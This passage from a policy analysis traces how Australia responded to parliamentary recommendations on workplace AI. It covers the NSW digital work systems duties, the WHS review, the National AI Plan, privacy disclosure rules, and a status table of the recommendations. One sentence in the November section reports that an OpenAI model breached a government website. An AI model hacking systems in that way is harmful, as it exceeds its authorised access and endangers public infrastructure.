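The Senate committee heard a good deal of support for using safety law, but witnesses wanted different things from it. The Human Rights Law Centre saw the WHS laws as a model for AI regulation generally, because both aim to find and reduce risks, and thought this approach would be compatible with the EU's AI Act. Elizabeth O'Shea of Digital Rights Watch focused mainly on consultation, saying that employers who impose AI on staff are then surprised when it doesn't work or when people feel exploited. Peter Lewis of the think tank Per Capita thought that safety-style schemes could build a workplace culture that makes people less wary of AI. In the evidence the committee set out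 on this point, only the Victorian Trades Hall Council called for specific amendments to the model laws. It wanted them to recognise the psychosocial risk of AI-driven surveillance.

The committee concluded that Australia's "longstanding and uncontroversial" approach to safety, which involves governments, employers and unions, could expand to cover AI, according to HRD's *Unions express support for Senate report's recommendations*. None of this evidence showed a harm to workers' health that the existing duty fails to cover. The better argument for new wording is that, in practice, employers may not realise that a general duty that doesn't mention software applies to their rosters, and a worker or inspector who can't examine an algorithm will struggle to prove a breach.

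### The New South Wales law

New South Wales legislated on both points. The new duty first appeared in a workers compensation bill introduced on 6 August 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSW work health and safety law update*. Parliament eventually enacted it through a separate bill, which passed both houses on 12 February 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *NSW becomes first Australian state to regulate digital safety risks*. The bill received assent on 18 February.

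The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The 2025 version also listed software, according to HSF Kramer's *Further WHS reforms*. Dropping the word probably changes little, since nearly all software uses algorithms. The definition covers far more than AI, so an employer could not avoid it by arguing that its rostering program follows fixed rules.

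The Act makes three main changes, set out in SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*:

- The primary duty now expressly includes ensuring that a PCBU's use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk.
- A new section, 21A, imposes a separate duty where such a system allocates work, and names risks that the PCBU must consider.
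- Union officials who hold a safety entry permit can require "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a system relevant to a suspected breach.

 

When it announced the bill, the NSW Government listed the risks as unsafe workloads, unreasonable performance tracking, excessive surveillance and discriminatory allocation of work. *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, an article in the legal journal LSJ, gives a similar list for section 21A. The article predicts that SafeWork NSW will move towards proactive audits, in which compliance may depend on whether an employer can explain how its system allocates work. The insurer that could not tell union members why its rosters had changed would struggle to pass such an audit.

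Section 21A would apply to the warehouse if the software assigns picking tasks, and the expanded primary duty would apply either way. Although discrimination is among the named risks, neither provision would help the rejected applicant, because both protect workers rather than job applicants.

Lawyers, officials and lobbyists disagree about how much of this is new. The law firm Holding Redlich argued that the primary duty had always required employers to provide for health and safety, and that section 21A makes clear that this duty covers digital systems. The state government said that the bill "clarifies and adds to" existing duties. Elizabeth Greenwood of Business NSW, an employer body, wrote in *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (2026) that the bill expands the primary duty and creates a new one. The duties should change little for an employer that already managed these risks properly, and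 the clearest addition is the union inspection power.

Shadow AI Watch, an anonymously run site and so a weak source, reported objections to the bill from two employer groups, Business NSW and the Australian Industry Group. Employers have an evident reason to worry about inspections, since a work system may hold commercial secrets and personal information about staff. The case for the inspection power is that an official walking through a warehouse can see a missing machine guard but not a picking algorithm. OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*, from the union side, presented the Act as clarifying what employers must do.

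Parliament accepted opposition amendments to the bill's timing, rights and obligations, according to Mallesons' *New AI-related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*. Under the Act as passed, a permit holder must give 48 hours' to 14 days' notice and follow guidelines on which SafeWork NSW has consulted the public. The permit holder's power cannot start until at least a month after SafeWork NSW publishes the first guidelines.

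Only the provisions needed to prepare the guidelines commenced on assent, and in April 2026 SafeWork NSW still listed the main duties as awaiting proclamation. The regulator said the duties would start after the guidelines were published. Holding Redlich noted that the core duties do not legally have to wait for the guidelines.

### The Best Practice Review

The New South Wales minister must review the Act if Safe Work Australia develops model laws on substantially the same subject. Such laws would most likely come from the Best Practice Review, which the federal government had been relying on since April 2026. Work health and safety ministers requested the review in September 2024 to make sure that the model laws give workers the highest level of protection, according to Safe Work Australia's *Best practice review*. A discussion paper followed a year later and drew 118 written responses,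 as Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026) recorded.

In the consultation, unions sought stronger rights to consultation, representation and participation, while businesses wanted laws that were easy to understand and based on their industries. Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws* also reported a call for more attention to emerging risks, including AI, and growing concern about differences between jurisdictions. The New South Wales Act adds another difference, at least until other governments pass similar laws.

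The Review, released on 19 October 2026, calls for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies to address surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control, according to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). These hazards are much the same as those in the warehouse. The Review also recommends stronger consultation and representation rights, better enforcement and stronger protection against psychosocial hazards.

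The ACTU welcomed the Review and argued that unions should be able to act against employers when a regulator cannot or will not prosecute. The ACTU (2026) had asked in its submission for stronger rights for unions and safety representatives throughout the model laws. These rights could matter as much for AI as the strategy does, because they would give workers more say over any system that affects their health.

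A strategy does not create duties by itself, so to bind employers across the country, ministers would have to agree on changes to the model laws and each jurisdiction would have to adopt them. None of the recommendations in the ACTU's summary concerns the duties of designers. Even if governments carried out all of them, the business that writes the warehouse software could remain outside the safety laws.

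## What the government did with the recommendations

By December 2026 the government had not created a high-risk category for workplace AI. It relied on existing law instead, opened talks with unions and employers, and announced legislation for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

### The National AI Plan

The government changed direction before it answered either committee. On 2 December 2025 it released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). Under the plan, established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and each regulator would handle the harms in its own field.

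The plan does not mention the mandatory guardrails that the same department had proposed in September 2024. Lawyers and academics took the omission as a decision to drop them. The law firm MinterEllison told business leaders in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that Australia would have no standalone AI Act and would not mandate the guardrails. Academics at ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, wrote that the government had "officially abandoned" them. Nothing the government has done for employers since then contradicts this reading. The plan does not explain the change, although in January 2024 the government had acknowledged that existing law did not adequately address the risks of AI.

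The department accepted many of the committees' concerns about AI at work. It wrote that tools for hiring and allocating tasks can bring surveillance, bias, discrimination in rostering and a loss of autonomy. It responded mostly by describing good practice, which the plan does not make compulsory. It said employers should consult workers meaningfully, including on the design of AI systems, and be open about how algorithms manage performance and what data they use.

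The government promised to analyse whether workplace relations rules respond to the risks of AI, and to set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and advise regulators. The institute has $29.8 million over four years but no power to regulate. In *Keep Australians safe*, the chapter on harms, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources left open the possibility of new law, writing that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

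Academic critics thought new laws were already justified. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* argued that the difficulties of applying existing laws to AI, which the government had identified years earlier, "have not gone away". It noted that the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, favoured relying on existing laws, but said the evidence did not support this approach well.

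### Two responses, arranged by theme

The government responded to the House committee in March 2026, 13 months after that committee's report, and tabled its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after that committee's report. It did not accept or reject the recommendations one by one in either response.

In the House response, the Australian Government (2026) grouped the 21 recommendations under the plan's three goals. It placed 19 of them, including the one on high-risk classification, under "Keeping Australians safe". In the Senate response, the Australian Government (2026) used seven themes, and put the recommendations on high-risk AI at work and on safety law under two of them, AI regulation and support for workers. Readers can find the section that covers a recommendation, but they have to infer the government's answer from a description of current policy. The government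 was more direct about another inquiry, and said in the Senate response that it had accepted two recommendations on automated decisions from the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to raise welfare debts.

Neither response proposes a high-risk category or gives a reason for rejecting one. The House response comes closest when it refers to "higher-risk AI use cases", but only in the public service. Federal agencies will have an AI review committee and an impact assessment tool to strengthen oversight of such uses. The government has therefore accepted that some uses of AI in its own agencies need closer checks, but has not extended the idea to private employers.

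The government based part of its case for moving slowly on a jobs forecast by Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency. The agency found that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation and that the largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. It assumed the capabilities of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in March 2023, so its analysis was out of date by the time the government tabled its response. The government acknowledged that the direct effects on the labour market were uncertain.

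### The argument that existing law is enough

The government argued that Australia's workplace laws set out principles and do not depend on any particular technology. An employer that uses AI has the same duties as one that does not, and it cannot shift liability to the system. The Australian Government gave several examples:

- If a rejected applicant claims discrimination under the Fair Work Act, the employer must prove that a protected attribute, such as her sex, was not the reason.
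- Employers must consult on changes to rosters and on significant workplace changes, which could include new AI systems.
- The ordinary redundancy rules apply when AI replaces a job.
- Safety law requires employers to manage the risks of intrusive surveillance and more intense work.

The government's argument is sound on employers' liability, where it answers part of the House committee's second recommendation, but it is less convincing on developers. The government stated that the safety duties of designers and suppliers extend to software, although the model law's definition of "plant" does not mention software. In the same response, it reported that Safe Work Australia was examining those duties to ensure that they cover risks from the design of software, including AI, which suggests that the law is not already clear. The department also acknowledged in the plan that businesses are often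 uncertain about their liability when they adopt AI, and promised to clarify how existing laws apply.

A well-qualified woman rejected by a biased tool is a harder case. The employer holds the evidence, so the rule that makes it prove its reasons helps her, but only once she makes a claim, and she may never learn that software screened her application.

A claim under the Fair Work Act would depend on the employer's reason. The recruiter could honestly testify that nobody considered her sex, even though the tool may have marked her down for a career break or membership of a women's sports team. The Sex Discrimination Act may suit her better because it also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral but unreasonable requirement disadvantages women. She would still have to identify the requirement and show the disadvantage, probably with data that only the employer or the developer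 holds.

The government also relied on consultation to provide transparency, but employers have a duty to consult their workers, not job applicants. Applicants therefore have a remedy under existing law but no reliable way to find out that they need it.

### The privacy rule of 10 December 2026

A change to the Privacy Act meets part of the House committee's request for disclosure. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they substantially automate, and which kinds of personal information they use in those decisions. The rule also covers software that does something closely tied to a decision, so it probably applies to a CV-ranking tool even when a recruiter makes the final choice.

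The applicant would have to read the privacy policy to benefit. She might learn from it that the company uses software to screen applications, which is enough to prompt a question. The company need not tell her how the tool ranked her or why, and the rule does not require anyone to test the tool for bias.

Two exemptions narrow the rule further. The Privacy Act does not apply to most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less. It also does not apply when private employers handle records about current or former employees for purposes directly related to the employment. This employee records exemption does not cover unsuccessful applicants, because the company never employed them.

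The exemption matters more in the warehouse where software sets the pace. The employer could probably omit from its privacy policy how the software uses employees' picking records to select people for discipline. The exemption does not cover records about contractors or employees of federal agencies. In the 2019 case of a sawmill worker who was dismissed for refusing to give his fingerprints, the Fair Work Commission held that the exemption applies to records an employer already has, not to the collection of new ones. Privacy law can therefore affect how a private employer starts monitoring its staff, but it has much less effect on how the employer uses the results. The new rule is most useful to job applicants, whom safety law hardly protects, and least useful to existing employees.

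In 2022, a review of the Privacy Act proposed that people should be able to ask for meaningful information about how an organisation makes substantially automated decisions about them. The Australian Government has said it is still considering this right to an explanation as part of its work on automated decisions in government services. If it limits the right to those services, a person rejected by a private company will not be able to use it.

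### The follow-up work

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is analysing whether workplace laws address the risks of AI, which is close to the review of the Fair Work Act that the House committee wanted. The government's response to the committee sets no completion date. In briefing papers released under freedom of information law, with many pages deleted, officials wrote that the department was "continuing to assess" how well current frameworks suit modern workplaces.

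**Talks with unions and employers.** The employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, launched a forum on AI at work in April 2026. In her speech *AFR Workforce Summit, Sydney*, she called the effects of AI in the workplace a critical policy issue. The government refused to give unions a veto over the technology, according to HRD's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI*. In another speech, published by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Rishworth said the forum's members had identified five themes: trust, capability, transparency, safety and productivity. She warned that workers would resist AI if employers ignored their concerns. Unions and employers still disagree about how far the law should compel consultation.

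On 27 November 2025, after a referral from the minister, a House committee adopted an inquiry into the National Employment Standards, which set minimum conditions for employees. The inquiry is to examine whether the standards remain fit for purpose as work changes. That scope is broad enough to include AI, but any recommendations would need another government response before they could lead to legislation.

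The October 2026 review of the model safety laws, with its call for a national AI strategy, likewise depends on decisions by ministers.

### The July framework

On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. According to the Australian Government's media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, the standards would make large data centres underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. Writers, artists and journalists would keep control over the use of their work to train AI. The release includes a promise not to undercut working conditions but sets no rules for employers that use AI.

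On the same day, the government created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to design the standards and prepare the legislation. Ministers expect to introduce the legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said the new office would just create more bureaucracy, The New Daily (2026) reported.

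The government published a separate list of AI safety priorities on 20 July, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Workplace safety is on the list, but the ministers' statement, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, leaves it to the forum of unions and employers. The other priorities include a legal duty on AI companies to build in safety, a second round of privacy reform, and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The privacy reform could matter to employees if it narrows the privacy exemption for employee records. The framework would not apply to private employers.

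Some of the remaining questions are for the states to decide, because the Fair Work Act largely leaves the regulation of workplace surveillance to them. Victoria put forward its own surveillance proposals in July 2026.

### The November announcements

On 10 November, Albanese said that AI companies operating in Australia would face mandatory safeguards. They would have to report security breaches and submit frontier models to independent checks, and a new regulator would oversee them. The announcement followed a series of hacking incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model breached an Australian government website, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

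These rules for AI are binding, but they would not classify an employer's use of it as high-risk. They apply to companies that build powerful models, while the committees were concerned with how employers use software. The CV-ranking tool may use a small model that no frontier company built, and the warehouse program may follow fixed rules and contain no AI. Even if an employer uses a frontier model, independent checks for hacking ability would reveal little about whether it ranks women fairly or sets a safe picking rate. The employer would have no new duty to inform applicants, consult staff or keep records.

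The announcement comes closer to the Senate committee's third recommendation, which would have put general-purpose models on the high-risk list. The new safeguards would apply to some of the developers the committee had in mind, but only for their most capable models.

On 12 November the government followed with a draft voluntary guide to AI at work. The guide does address employers, but it is weaker than the code of practice the House committee requested because it lacks an approved code's status as evidence in court.

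### Reactions

The ACTU praised the mandatory protections and the plan for a dedicated regulator in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, but its own demands went further. A few days earlier, its secretary, Melissa Donnelly, had told the Joint Select Committee on AI that existing rules did not adequately protect workers from job losses, surveillance or the use of their work to train AI without proper consent. Sugue (2026) reported in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* that she called for a regulator with powers to enforce labour protections where employers use AI. A regulator for frontier companies could not enforce those protections unless the legislation also gave it authority over employers.

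The Australian Services Union had complained to the same committee that the introduction of AI was "uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric". The union wanted more transparency about the changes employers expect AI to bring (McNamara, 2026). The Greens criticised the government for making its workplace guide voluntary.

The outcome for employers is closer to what business groups sought from the two inquiries. The government is relying first on existing rules for workplaces, as the Digital Industry Group had urged, while planning new rules for data centres and frontier AI developers.

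### Status of the main recommendations

The government did not mark recommendations as accepted or rejected, so the table compares each one with what the government had done by early December 2026.

| Recommendation | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Senate 1: a new Act for high-risk uses of AI | Not taken up | The planned AI Standards legislation has a different scope |
| Senate 2: define high-risk by principles and a list | Not taken up | Neither response contains a definition |
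| Senate 3: treat general-purpose models as high-risk | Under review | The government announced safeguards for frontier models only, with no high-risk category |
| Senate 5: treat AI that affects rights at work as high-risk | Not taken up | The government relies on existing law |
| Senate 6: extend and apply safety law to AI | Partly met | Safe Work Australia confirmed that existing duties apply; changes to the model laws await ministers |
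| Senate 7: consult on further regulation | Partly met | The forum of unions and employers is discussing AI at work |
| House 1: treat employment AI as high-risk and adopt the guardrails | Not taken up | The National AI Plan does not mention the guardrails |
| House 2: review the Fair Work Act | Under review | The department is analysing workplace laws |
| House 13: a code of practice on AI and ADM | Partly met | Safe Work Australia issued guidance, which has less legal weight than a code |
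| House 15: disclose the use of AI and ADM | Partly met | The privacy rule starts on 10 December 2026, with exemptions |
| House 15: a right to an explanation | Under review | The government is considering it as part of its work on government services |
| House 15: ban final decisions without human oversight | Not taken up | The House response proposes no ban |
| House 18: stronger consultation on major changes | Under review | The present duty continues while the department analyses workplace laws |
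| House 20: measures against bias, including independent audits | Not taken up | The government relies on discrimination and safety law |
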